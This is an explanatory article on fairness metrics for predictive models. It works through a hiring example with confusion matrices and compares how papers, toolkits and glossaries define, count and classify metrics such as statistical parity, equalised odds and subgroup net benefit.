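# What counts as a fairness metric: definitions, classifications and overlap

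## How a fairness metric is calculated

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, extra medical care, a job interview or bail. Such a model can work well on average and still serve some groups worse than others. A fairness metric is a number that measures how far a model is from meeting a stated condition of fairness, such as selecting equal shares of women and men. The condition is called a fairness notion, or criterion, and a model either meets it or fails it.

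Arguments about such conditions are older than machine learning. American researchers disputed the fairness of tests in the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The subject drew wide attention again in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Researchers have since proposed many more metrics. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) counted 63 for medical prediction models alone in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*.

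### From a score to a table of errors

For example, a model that screens job applicants might use information such as education and work history to compute a score, S, between 0 and 1, with higher values for applicants who look more likely to be qualified. The employer interviews everyone who scores above a threshold, say 0.5. D is the decision (1 for an interview, 0 for a rejection), Y is the true outcome (1 if the applicant is qualified, 0 if not), and G is the applicant's group. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, age or ethnicity, is called the sensitive attribute.

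The model does not have to use the sensitive attribute as an input. Removing it does little to ensure fairness, however, because many inputs that each correlate slightly with sex will together predict it with high accuracy, as the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains.

Comparing D with Y places each applicant in one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B.

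| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): qualified, selected | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives (FN): qualified, rejected | 10 | 4 |
| False positives (FP): unqualified, selected | 10 | 16 |
| True negatives (TN): unqualified, rejected | 40 | 64 |

Almost every common fairness metric for yes-or-no decisions starts from rates that come out of these four counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
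|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/50 = 0.20 | 16/80 = 0.20 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50/100 = 0.50 | 32/100 = 0.32 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/32 = 0.50 |

The true positive rate is also called "recall" or "sensitivity", and precision is also called the "positive predictive value". "Positive" refers only to the outcome the model is meant to detect, which may be bad for the person. In hiring, a false negative means a qualified applicant misses out on an interview. In COMPAS, a positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend, so the harmful error is the false positive. *Classification* describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion.

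### Which notions the example meets

Statistical parity, which many authors call demographic parity, holds when the groups have equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The vertical bar means "among", so the left side is the share of applicants from group A who get an interview. One side is 0.50 and the other is 0.32, so the model fails to meet the criterion.

Two further notions come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that a qualified applicant has the same chance of an interview in either group:

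P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalised odds requires this and equal false positive rates as well:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The model meets both exactly, with 0.80 against 0.80 and 0.20 against 0.20.

Predictive parity turns the condition round and looks only at the people the model selected. In the form that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives it for a score with a threshold, it requires equal precision:

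P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The model also fails predictive parity, because 80% of the candidates it selects from group A can do the job, compared with 50% of those from group B. Its error rates are the same in both groups. The gap arises because the groups contain different shares of qualified people, and when those shares differ, no imperfect model can satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds. COMPAS showed the opposite pattern. Chouldechova found that it roughly satisfied predictive parity at every "high risk" cut-off of 4 or above on its ten-point scale, but that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants at all of those cut-offs.

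Hardt and colleagues had two complaints about statistical parity, and both apply to this example. The first is that a more accurate model can look less fair. A perfect model would select the 50 qualified people in group A and the 20 in group B, so its selection rates would differ by 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the flawed model. The second is that an employer can satisfy statistical parity while selecting carelessly in one group. It could keep the model for group A and select 50 people from group B at random. The selection rates would both be 0.50, but on average only 10 of the 50 people selected from group B would be qualified.

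Statistical parity needs only the decisions and the groups. The other notions need the true outcome, Y, which is often missing or hard to obtain. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In medicine, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) report in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* that labelling a single image takes 2 to 15 minutes, so an auditor may know the true outcome for only a small part of the records. They estimate the missing outcomes from the labelled cases, separately within each group. In two audits on health data, this cut the variance of the results by about half compared with using the labelled cases alone.

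Other definitions use the score without a threshold. A score is calibrated by group if, for every score s and group g, a fraction s of the people in that group with that score have a positive outcome: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s. For example, in each group, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 should be qualified.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC parity requires the same value in each group. Calibration and the AUROC cannot be calculated from the table above because it contains decisions and no scores. The distinction between scores and decisions matters in practice because a different threshold would change all four cells of the table. Matos and colleagues collected 63 medical metrics,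 33 of which depend on a threshold, and they object that the threshold is often chosen arbitrarily.

### "Bias" and "discrimination"

Statisticians describe the AUROC as a measure of discrimination. In their sense, a model discriminates well if its scores separate people who have the outcome from people who do not. In the social and legal sense, discrimination is prejudicial treatment of people because of the group they belong to. Gao and Gronsbell use the statistical sense when they list "accuracy, discrimination, and calibration" as things to audit. Hardt and colleagues use the social and legal sense when they propose a criterion for discrimination "against a specified sensitive attribute".

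"Bias" also has both a social and a statistical meaning. In the social sense, a biased system consistently puts a person or group at a disadvantage. In statistics, bias is a consistent error in one direction, the expected difference between an estimate and the true value. Matos and colleagues define both words in both senses in a glossary, and they left "bias" out of their literature search because it was too ambiguous.

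*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that a measure of social bias can be statistically biased. Suppose a model truly selects two groups at the same rate. Finite samples will still show gaps between them by chance. Because the size of a gap cannot be negative, these gaps do not cancel out, and the average measured gap is above the true gap of zero. The overestimate is larger when the groups are smaller.

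### The choices inside one number

Statistical parity fails in the example, but that verdict is not yet a metric. Turning the table of errors into a single number, and then judging that number, takes several more decisions. *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) breaks known measures into the same four components: the groups to compare, a base measure for each group, a way of comparing two groups, and a way of reducing many comparisons to one value. Judging the result "fair" or "unfair" also requires setting a tolerance.

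The base measure is the quantity computed for each group before any comparison. It can be one of the rates above or a more detailed measure. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) builds on earlier work that gives each cell of the confusion matrix a value for the person concerned. Suppose the 200 applicants are instead applying for loans. A loan is worth +1 to someone who can repay it and −1 to someone who will default, and a refusal is worth 0. The average benefit is then (40 − 10)/100 = 0.30 in group A and (16 − 16)/100 = 0 in group B. Although the groups have equal error rates, lending makes group A better off on average and leaves group B no better off than if every applicant had been refused.

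The auditor next chooses which groups to compare. Comparing A with B gives a gap in selection rates of 0.18, while comparing each with the whole pool of applicants, whose selection rate is 0.41, gives a gap of 0.09. With more than one sensitive attribute, the groups may be combinations such as older Black women. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos even treat each individual as a group of one.

The comparison rule then turns the base measures into one number. For the same two selection rates, 0.50 and 0.32, the difference is 0.18 and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.64. One of the rules that Lum and colleagues catalogue inverts the ratio, which gives 1.56. The variance between the groups is 0.016. A rule that uses only the worst-off group's rate gives 0.32. Rewording the outcome can change the result under some rules but not others. Counting rejections instead of interviews gives rates of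 0.50 and 0.68, which leaves the difference at 0.18 but changes the ratio from 0.64 to 0.74.

Equalised odds needs an extra step because it involves two rates and so produces two gaps. The software library Fairlearn reports the larger one. Matos and colleagues advise against this combined figure because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, and they prefer reporting both rates. The figure can also depend on very few people. Fairlearn's documentation page *Common fairness metrics* calculates it for 18 invented people in three groups and gets a gap of 1.0, the largest possible. That gap comes entirely from the difference in false positive rates between two groups. The rate is 1 in a group with two people whose true outcome is negative, and 0 in a group with only one such person.

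Metrics calculated from larger samples are also uncertain. If the 200 applicants were a random sample from a bigger pool, the gap of 0.18 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.31. According to Matos and colleagues, authors who report fairness metrics rarely give such intervals.

Finally, tolerance is the range of values that someone agrees to report as fair. *Classification* gives two ways to relax statistical parity by a slack of 0.2. One allows the groups' selection rates to differ by up to 0.2, and the hiring model passes because its rates, 0.50 and 0.32, differ by 0.18. The other requires the ratio of the rates to be at least 0.8, and the model fails because its ratio is 0.64. Both tests use the same predictions, base measure, groups and slack.

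The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal employment law, where a lower ratio is one form of initial evidence that illegal discrimination may have occurred. A court would still look for a causal link. Fairlearn's documentation warns that the rule has no validity outside US employment law, though researchers and developers often use it as a general test of a model's fairness.

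Gao and Gronsbell list seven base measures, and Lum and colleagues list six comparison rules. Pairing every measure with every rule gives 42 combinations, even before anyone chooses the groups or a tolerance, which helps explain why the literature contains dozens of metrics.

Sources also name the steps of this calculation differently. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Wilms and Heitz call the selection rate and the true positive rate "metrics", the gap between groups a "fairness score", and the requirement that the score take a particular value a "fairness criterion". Fairlearn's documentation instead uses "fairness metric" for demographic parity, which is a condition. Someone who asks for the hiring model's statistical parity metric might therefore receive the two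 selection rates (0.50 and 0.32), the gap of 0.18, the requirement that the rates be equal, or the answer "unfair".

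## What different authors count as a fairness metric

When Matos and colleagues set out to review medical models, they found that the literature often leaves the term "fairness metric" vague, so they wrote their own definition. They define a fairness metric as a measure of how far a model's output "does or does not discriminate", in the social sense, against people or groups identified by a sensitive attribute. Their wording varies slightly within the review. The abstract uses "whether a model discriminates", which a yes or no could answer. The glossary uses only "does not discriminate", which suggests that a higher number means a fairer model, although a larger gap in selection rates means a less fair one.

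*Fairness Metrics Ontology* (McGuinness, Powers and colleagues, 2022), a machine-readable dictionary of concepts and the links between them, defines a fairness metric as "a measurement of some fairness notion in a machine-learning model or dataset" for particular groups of people. It defines a fairness notion separately, as a formal definition of fairness that a predictive model can satisfy. Matos and colleagues separate metrics from notions in the same way.

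*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduced IBM's software toolkit of the same name (AIF360), defines a fairness metric as "a quantification of unwanted bias in training data or models". By "unwanted bias", Bellamy and colleagues mean bias that gives privileged groups a systematic advantage. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), which tests how far metrics agree with one another, uses the same definition, and the wording also appears in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022).

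Google's glossary of fairness terms defines a fairness metric as "a mathematical definition of 'fairness' that is measurable". Under this definition, the metric is the fairness condition itself. Fairlearn's guide also calls demographic parity a metric, and offers two functions to measure it, one for the difference in selection rates and one for their ratio.

In *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, Mendez and Kampik (2026) define a "fairness measure" as any function that gives a distribution of resources a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means fair. This definition covers both graded scores and yes-or-no conditions, since a yes-or-no condition is a measure that returns only 0 or 1.

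### A condition and its measurement

Google's glossary describes adding a penalty to a model's training for "violating a fairness metric". This makes sense only if the metric is a condition, because a model cannot violate a number. The glossary's entry on the incompatibility of fairness metrics explains that some "notions of fairness" cannot hold at the same time, so it uses "metric" and "notion" to mean the same thing.

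One good reason to distinguish a fairness condition from a measurement of it is that the same condition can be measured in many ways. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that even after someone has settled on a fairness notion, they still have to decide how to quantify the degree of unfairness.

The other is that a number can reach its ideal value while the condition fails. AIF360 includes a metric called the average odds difference, which is the mean of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Suppose that a hiring model has these rates:

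| | Group A | Group B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

The average of the two gaps is 0, the ideal value. The model still violates both conditions of equalised odds, because it rejects qualified people and selects unqualified people twice as often in group B as in group A. An auditor who treated this average as equalised odds would pass the model. AIF360 also has a version that averages the absolute values of the gaps, which gives 0.20.

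### Seven hard cases

The definitions look similar but differ on borderline cases. Three of the cases below need explaining. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group. Individual fairness requires a distance between people that measures how alike they are for the purpose of the decision. Jain's index measures how evenly users share a resource, such as the capacity of a computer network. The answers follow the wording of each definition, and notes mark where a paper's own list departs from it.

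| Case | Matos and colleagues | McGuinness and colleagues | Majumder and colleagues | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity as a yes-or-no condition | No: it is a notion | No: it is a notion | No: it gives no amount of bias | Yes: it is a measurable definition |
| Counterfactual fairness | No: it is their example of a notion | No: it is a notion, though a measurement of it would count | No: it gives no amount of bias | Yes: the glossary calls it a metric |
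| One selection rate, with no group comparison | No: it cannot show discrimination | No: it is a "statistical metric" | No, but their list includes it | No: it states no condition |
| A gap between groups in a dataset, with no model | No: there is no model output | Yes: they allow datasets | Yes: they allow training data | Unclear: the definition names no object |
| A table of accuracy by group | No: nobody has compared the figures yet | No: it holds "statistical metrics" | No: it gives no amount of bias | No: it states no condition |
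| The distance between two people | No: it is an input to individual fairness | No: it is an "input difference metric" | No: it measures likeness, not bias | No: it is a "similarity metric" |
| Jain's index for network capacity | No: there is no model or sensitive attribute | No: there is no model and there are no groups | No: there is no model or training data | Arguably: it is measurable, but lies outside machine learning |

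**Counterfactual fairness.** Under Google's definition, a model passes if it gives the same result to two people who are identical except for a sensitive attribute. A hiring model that does not use the applicant's group as an input passes automatically, even if it relies on other inputs that stand in for the group. A causal version is harder to pass. The model must make the same decision it would have made if the applicant had belonged to the other group all along, with whatever difference that would have made to their education and work history. To test this, an auditor needs a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else, and has no real person to check the result against.

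In a preprint of their review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), Matos and colleagues left out counterfactual fairness, while noting that later papers often refer to it as a metric. They said that it did not fit their definition of a metric, and that they excluded causal notions because these require counterfactual predictions or additional steps. The first reason is weak. Statistical parity is equally a condition, yet they include it, presumably because anyone can measure the gap. Departures from counterfactual fairness can also be measured, for example as the share of decisions that would change. McGuinness and colleagues define one such measure, "fairness degree", for models that predict a quantity. It is the largest difference in predictions between people who have identical features but different sensitive attributes. *I think this is fair* (2025),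 a study of how stakeholders assess fairness, includes a comparison of the actual world with a counterfactual one among its eight "fairness metrics".

Counterfactual fairness is therefore best described as a notion, and the share of decisions that change as one metric for it. The second reason for excluding it is stronger, at least for the causal version, because two auditors using different causal models could get different numbers from the same decisions.

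Majumder and colleagues list the overall selection rate as a fairness metric, although it makes no comparison between groups. They give its ideal value as 0, which a model could reach only by rejecting everyone. The entry comes from a toolkit's list of functions, and it is hard to see how the rate quantifies bias.

Other single-group figures have a better claim. Matos and colleagues count "worst-group recall", which is the lowest true positive rate of any group. It contains no gap, but it does tell an auditor how the worst-served group fares, which is what matters to someone who thinks fairness means raising the minimum. They also count subgroup net benefit, a measure of whether decisions do more good than harm in each group:

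net benefit = TPR × prevalence − FPR × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of the group with a positive outcome, and w is the odds at the decision threshold, which determines how much a false positive counts. At a threshold of 0.5, w is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the hiring model from the first section has a net benefit of 0.30 in group A and 0 in group B, which match the average benefits in the loan version of that example. Each figure describes one group, so readers have to make the comparison themselves. They have to do the same with a table of accuracy by group, so in practice such a table differs less from a fairness metric than the definition implies.

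**Datasets.** In the hiring example, 50% of applicants from group A and 20% of those from group B were qualified. If the employer kept those records to train a new model, AIF360 could report the difference of 0.30 before any training. Majumder and colleagues include four dataset metrics in their study. Matos and colleagues would exclude all four, because their definition of a fairness metric concerns a model's output.

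McGuinness and colleagues allow a metric to measure a notion in a dataset, which fits poorly with their definition of a notion as a property of a predictive model. Dataset and model metrics can also differ considerably. The gap in the records is 0.30, while the gap in the model's selection rates is 0.18. A dataset metric may reveal an unequal pattern that a model could learn, but it cannot replace measuring what the model does.

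### "Metric" as a distance

In mathematics, a metric is a rule for measuring distance. In the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, de Raaij (2026) gives the usual requirements. The distance from anything to itself is 0, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and going from x to y through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

Individual fairness uses distances of this kind to state precisely what it means to treat similar people similarly:

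D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) and M(y) are the chances of each outcome that the model assigns to them. D is the distance between those chances, and d is the distance between the people. The condition requires the distance between two people's chances to be no larger than the distance between the people. If one applicant has a 0.9 chance of an interview and another has a 0.6 chance, the distance between their chances is 0.3 under a standard choice of D. If the distance between the applicants under d is only 0.1, the model violates the condition.

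Some researchers call the distance d the "fairness metric", as Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) do in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*. They regard the lack of a widely accepted d for most tasks as the main barrier to wider use of individual fairness, so they propose learning d from examples. One of their methods starts from groups of items that a model ought to treat alike, such as "he" and "she" or a list of first names. It finds the directions in which the items in each group vary and builds a distance that ignores those directions. The other method uses people's judgments of whether two cases are comparable and fits a distance that makes those judgments likely.

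An auditor needs a fairness metric in this sense before judging a model. A value of 0.1 means that two people are much alike, and does not measure how fair the model is. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) contains both ideas under different names. Its "fairness metric" is the distance, which the algorithm has to learn from feedback. The paper also counts the pairs of people whom the algorithm treats too differently. It calls this count "fairness loss", though most other authors would call it a fairness metric.

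The distance d need not be a metric in the mathematical sense. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) relies on human auditors to judge similarity and requires only that d is never negative and is the same in both directions. An auditor might find Ann similar to Bea and Bea similar to Cara, but Ann far from Cara, which would violate the triangle inequality.

The numbers that other authors call fairness metrics often aren't metrics in the mathematical sense either. AIF360's difference in selection rates can be negative, and a ratio of selection rates equals 1, not 0, when the groups have the same rate. In software, "metric" means a measured quantity.

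### Indices for sharing things out

Economists and network engineers had numbers for fairness long before machine learning researchers did. Their problem was how evenly people share something, with no prediction involved. Jain's index, which dates from the 1980s, takes the amounts x₁ to xₙ that n users receive:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

If four users each get 10 units of capacity, J is 40²/(4 × 400) = 1. If one user gets all 40 units, J is 40²/(4 × 1,600) = 0.25.

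When J is calculated over individual applicants in the hiring model, it doesn't measure fairness between groups. If an interview counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and the model gives 82 interviews to 200 applicants, J is 82²/(200 × 82) = 0.41, which is the overall selection rate. J would still be 0.41 if all 82 interviews had gone to people from group A, because the index doesn't use group membership. Applied instead to the two groups' selection rates, 0.50 and 0.32, the same formula gives 0.95 and does measure closeness to statistical parity. Whether the index counts as a fairness metric for a model therefore depends on the values it is applied to.

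AIF360 already contains an index with a similar history, the Theil index, which comes from research on income inequality. The toolkit replaces income with a "benefit" for each person, which is 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved selection and 0 for an undeserved rejection. The index is 0 when everyone receives the same benefit, and it is 0.11 for the hiring model. Like Jain's index, the basic version ignores groups, but Majumder and colleagues include it in their list. A definition that requires a sensitive attribute would therefore exclude a metric already in a widely used toolkit.

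Mendez and Kampik treat the Gini, Theil and Jain indices as fairness measures alongside group and individual fairness. One of their examples is Australia's Child Care Subsidy. Dividing the budget for the last quarter of 2024 equally among families would give each family about 1,275 Australian dollars a month, while dividing it equally among children would give about 896 dollars for each child. Families with several children would do better under the second division. An auditor of a hiring model makes a related choice when deciding which groups to compare.

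### Why the ambiguity persists

One reason is that authors give a condition, the number that measures it and the pass mark the same name. "Disparate impact" is a striking example:

- Google uses it for a situation in which decisions affect some groups disproportionately.
- Fairlearn's guide notes that some people use it as another name for demographic parity, which is a condition.
- Majumder and colleagues use it for the ratio of two selection rates. It appears twice in their list, once as a metric for models and once as a metric for datasets.
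- McGuinness and colleagues define it as the ratio and add, in the same entry, that the industry standard is a value of at least 0.80.

The pass mark also varies. AIF360 reports a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. A ratio of 0.82 passes, but if the auditor swaps the two groups, it becomes 1.22 and fails.

This loose use of "metric" does little harm within one paper, where a formula usually shows what the authors mean, so they have little reason to correct it. In *Aequitas*, which presents another audit toolkit, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) write that there is no consensus on which "metric/definition" to use. Bellamy and colleagues define a metric as a quantification, but they also describe the dispute over COMPAS as a disagreement about "the right fairness metric". The two sides disagreed about which condition a fair model should meet, so choosing between a difference and a ratio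 would not have settled the dispute.

The field also took its vocabulary from other fields. Engineers already called accuracy a metric, mathematicians used the word for a distance, economists had indices, and US employment law set a pass mark. The word for a fairness condition varies too. Matos and colleagues call it a notion, Wilms and Heitz a criterion, and de Raaij an axiom.

### How the definition changes the count

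Bellamy and colleagues reported 71 metrics in AIF360 in 2018. Their count includes dataset metrics and "distortion" metrics, which compare a person's record before and after an algorithm alters it. In 2021, Majumder and colleagues counted 45 fairness metrics in the same toolkit and used 30 of them, leaving out distortion metrics and any that lacked a precise definition or a publication to serve as a baseline. The toolkit may have changed between the two counts, so different definitions of a fairness metric may not explain the whole difference between 71 and 45.

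The list of 30 allows a cleaner comparison, because the entries stay the same and only the rule for counting changes.

| Rule | Metrics left |
|---|---|
| Count every entry, as Majumder and colleagues do | 30 |
| Remove the selection rate, which compares no groups | 29 |
| Also remove the four dataset metrics, which need no model | 25 |
| Also remove the three indices that use no sensitive attribute | 22 |

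The last two rules follow from a strict reading of the definition by Matos and colleagues. Counting conditions, as Google does, would shorten the list further, because 15 of the remaining 22 entries are differences, ratios or averages of error rates and selection rates that correspond to only seven conditions. For example, the difference in true positive rates, the difference in false negative rates and the ratio of false negative rates all measure equal opportunity, since the true positive rate and false negative rate add up to 1 in each group.

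A broader definition can also lengthen a list. Matos and colleagues counted 63 fairness metrics for medical models. Their total would have been higher if they had accepted causal notions such as counterfactual fairness, which their glossary gives as an example of something that is not a metric.

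## The case for one definition and one classification

Researchers disagree about what a fairness metric is and about how to classify the metrics. Matos and colleagues found 12 conflicting classification schemes, or taxonomies, in the literature. People who favour a standard argue that, without one, researchers propose measures that already exist under another name, and someone checking a hospital's model finds dozens of metrics and little advice on which to use. They also argue that a shared scheme would help researchers see which kinds of metric nobody has developed yet.

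Two projects have tried to supply a standard. Matos and colleagues wrote one definition, sorted all the metrics they found for medical prediction models into one scheme, and rated them. McGuinness and colleagues built the Fairness Metrics Ontology, the machine-readable dictionary described in the previous section.

### Why the schemes conflict

Every fairness metric compares either groups or individuals, and it may or may not require the true outcomes. It may be a difference or a ratio. It also implies a view about which existing inequalities are acceptable. Classifications based on different properties therefore group the same metrics differently.

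*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) classifies statistical metrics twice, by the data they use and by the philosophical ideal behind them, such as John Rawls's view that people with equal talent and ambition should have equal prospects. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) divides fairness into group-level, similarity-based, causal and utility-based types. McGuinness and colleagues distinguish metrics by whether they compare groups using a difference, a ratio or a statistical test. The table applies each scheme's categories to the same five metrics.

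| Metric | Matos and colleagues | *The Fairness Field Guide* | *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* | McGuinness and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | No true outcomes, threshold | Predicted outcome only | Group level | Difference |
| Ratio of selection rates | No true outcomes, threshold | Predicted outcome only | Group level | Ratio |
| Difference in true positive rates | True outcomes, threshold | Predicted and actual outcomes | Group level | Difference |
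| Difference in AUROC | True outcomes, no threshold | Predicted probability and actual outcome | Group level | Difference |
| Share of decisions that would change if a person's group changed | Excluded | Not a statistical metric | Causal modelling | None of the three |

None of these placements is wrong. An auditor who has no data on true outcomes needs to know which metrics require them, and the heading "group level" doesn't indicate that. A programmer implementing a metric needs to know whether it is a difference or a ratio.

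Some conflicts have a worse cause. A single list of headings sorts metrics both by who is compared ("group level") and by what is compared ("based on utility"). A metric that reports how much good a model does in each group fits both headings, so two careful readers could file it under different ones.

### What the medical review found

Matos and colleagues searched five databases for work published between 2014 and October 2024. They found 927 records and screened the 820 that remained after they removed duplicates and ineligible items. Of these, 19 papers met their criteria, and they found 23 more by following up references, for a total of 42.

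The keyword search therefore found fewer than half of the papers. One reason may be that the team left "parity" and "disparity" out of its search terms, as well as "bias", because different disciplines use these words so loosely. That is itself an argument for a shared vocabulary. The team also had to rename metrics. After checking how its authors had calculated a "discrimination index", they listed it as F1-score parity. (The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate.)

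The 42 papers contained 63 metrics:

- 61 compare groups, and 2 compare individuals.
- 48 depend on performance, meaning that they check the model against true outcomes.
- 33 depend on a threshold.
- 19 were made for health care.
- 1 measures clinical utility, which is whether acting on the model's output does patients more good than harm.

These counts are the best evidence for the claim that a common scheme exposes gaps. Doctors care most about whether patients benefit, but only one metric in 63 measures that directly. Nearly half of the papers (20) came from AI research, compared with 14 from biomedicine and 8 from applied ethics.

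Matos and colleagues suspect "a methodological convenience bias", in which researchers favour metrics that are easy to compute. This is plausible for threshold-dependent metrics, which need only a table of errors. It is less convincing for the 48 metrics that depend on performance, because they require true outcomes, which are often the hardest data to obtain.

The total also depends on what counts as a separate metric, even when the team and the definition of a fairness metric stay the same. In the 2025 preprint, Matos and colleagues reported 62 metrics from 41 studies. The journal version has one more, which appears to be the ratio of two groups' AUROCs. In the preprint, they mentioned a hospital study that used this ratio, but they treated the ratio as a variant of the AUROC difference.

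### Three questions for choosing a metric

The scheme is also meant to help people choose a metric. One of the review's examples is a model that helps decide which men should have a prostate biopsy. Doctors may refer men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, but only a small proportion of those referred have high-grade cancer. A model that estimates each man's risk could spare many of the others a biopsy.

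The auditor first asks whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference. Biopsy results are a reliable sign of high-grade cancer, so the auditor chooses a performance-dependent metric, which checks the model against them.

In other cases the record is unfair. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a US model that used patients' health care costs as a proxy for their need. Black patients historically had less access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were. A model could predict cost accurately and still underestimate their needs. For such cases, Matos and colleagues recommend a performance-independent metric, such as the difference in selection rates, which does not use the recorded outcomes.

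They connect this choice to a distinction that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell drew in a 2021 law article. Bias-preserving metrics treat the patterns in the data as an acceptable baseline and require the model to perform equally well for each group. Bias-transforming metrics do not treat those patterns as an acceptable baseline, and usually require equal rates of positive predictions across groups.

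Testing a metric on a model that reproduces the recorded outcomes exactly, like the perfect hiring model in the first section, usually shows whether the metric is bias-preserving or bias-transforming. The model's true positive rate would be 1 in both groups, so a bias-preserving metric would show no unfairness, however those records came about. A bias-transforming metric would still show the gap of 0.30 in selection rates.

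The names "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" describe what tends to happen when someone adjusts a model to satisfy a metric. They can mislead because the metric alone does neither. Satisfying a bias-transforming metric also doesn't necessarily correct a faulty record. Matos and colleagues say that such a metric might have revealed the problem in the cost model earlier. But if Black patients were sicker on average, equal selection rates would still have given them too little care. The metric can help people notice a problem, but they still have to find out what each group needs.

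Next, the auditor decides whether to judge the model's scores or its decisions. If the biopsy model shows doctors a percentage and leaves the choice to them, the auditor should use a probability-based metric, which needs no threshold. If the model recommends a biopsy whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed level, a threshold-dependent metric fits better.

The last choice is which kind of performance to compare. For scores, the options are discrimination in the statistical sense (whether men with cancer score higher than men without it), calibration (whether the percentages are right), or an overall measure that mixes the two. For decisions, the options are "partial" metrics based on part of the table of errors, "summary" metrics such as accuracy, or clinical utility. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so the scheme leads to clinical utility here.

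### Subgroup net benefit

The only clinical utility metric in the review is subgroup net benefit, which applies the net benefit formula from the previous section to each group separately. The threshold sets the penalty for a false positive. Recommending a biopsy at a 10% risk implies accepting nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so the formula subtracts one ninth of a true positive for each false positive.

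Suppose that 1,000 men from each of two groups use the model, and that in both groups it catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of men without cancer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Men with high-grade cancer | 100 | 50 |
| Cancers flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Other men flagged | 180 | 190 |
| Net benefit of the model | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone | 0 | −0.056 |
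| Net benefit of a perfect model | 0.100 | 0.050 |

Using the model is worth as much as finding 60 cancers per 1,000 men in group A, and 19 per 1,000 in group B, with no unnecessary biopsies. Both groups do better with the model than if everyone or no one had a biopsy, which the error rates alone do not show.

The gap between the groups is harder to interpret. It is 0.041 for this model and 0.050 for a perfect one, so the better model looks less fair. Hardt and colleagues made the same complaint about statistical parity. Matos and colleagues acknowledge that groups with less disease will have a lower net benefit and regard this as expected. The metric is therefore more useful for comparing two models, or a model with current practice, within the same group.

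Its inventors used it this way. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built models of diabetes risk from the records of 477,558 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. According to Matos and colleagues, including ethnicity as an input raised the net benefit for Asian and Black participants.

### The ratings

Matos and colleagues rate each metric "recommended if", "use with caution" or "inadvisable". Counting the ratings by category shows that few metrics pass.

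| Kind of metric | Example | Recommended if | Use with caution | Inadvisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-independent, scores | Mean score parity | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Performance-independent, decisions | Statistical parity | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Discrimination (statistical) | AUROC parity | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Calibration | Equal calibration | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Overall score performance | Brier score parity | 0 | 5 | 0 |
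| Partial | Difference in true positive rates | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Summary | Accuracy gap | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Clinical utility | Subgroup net benefit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 25 | 35 |

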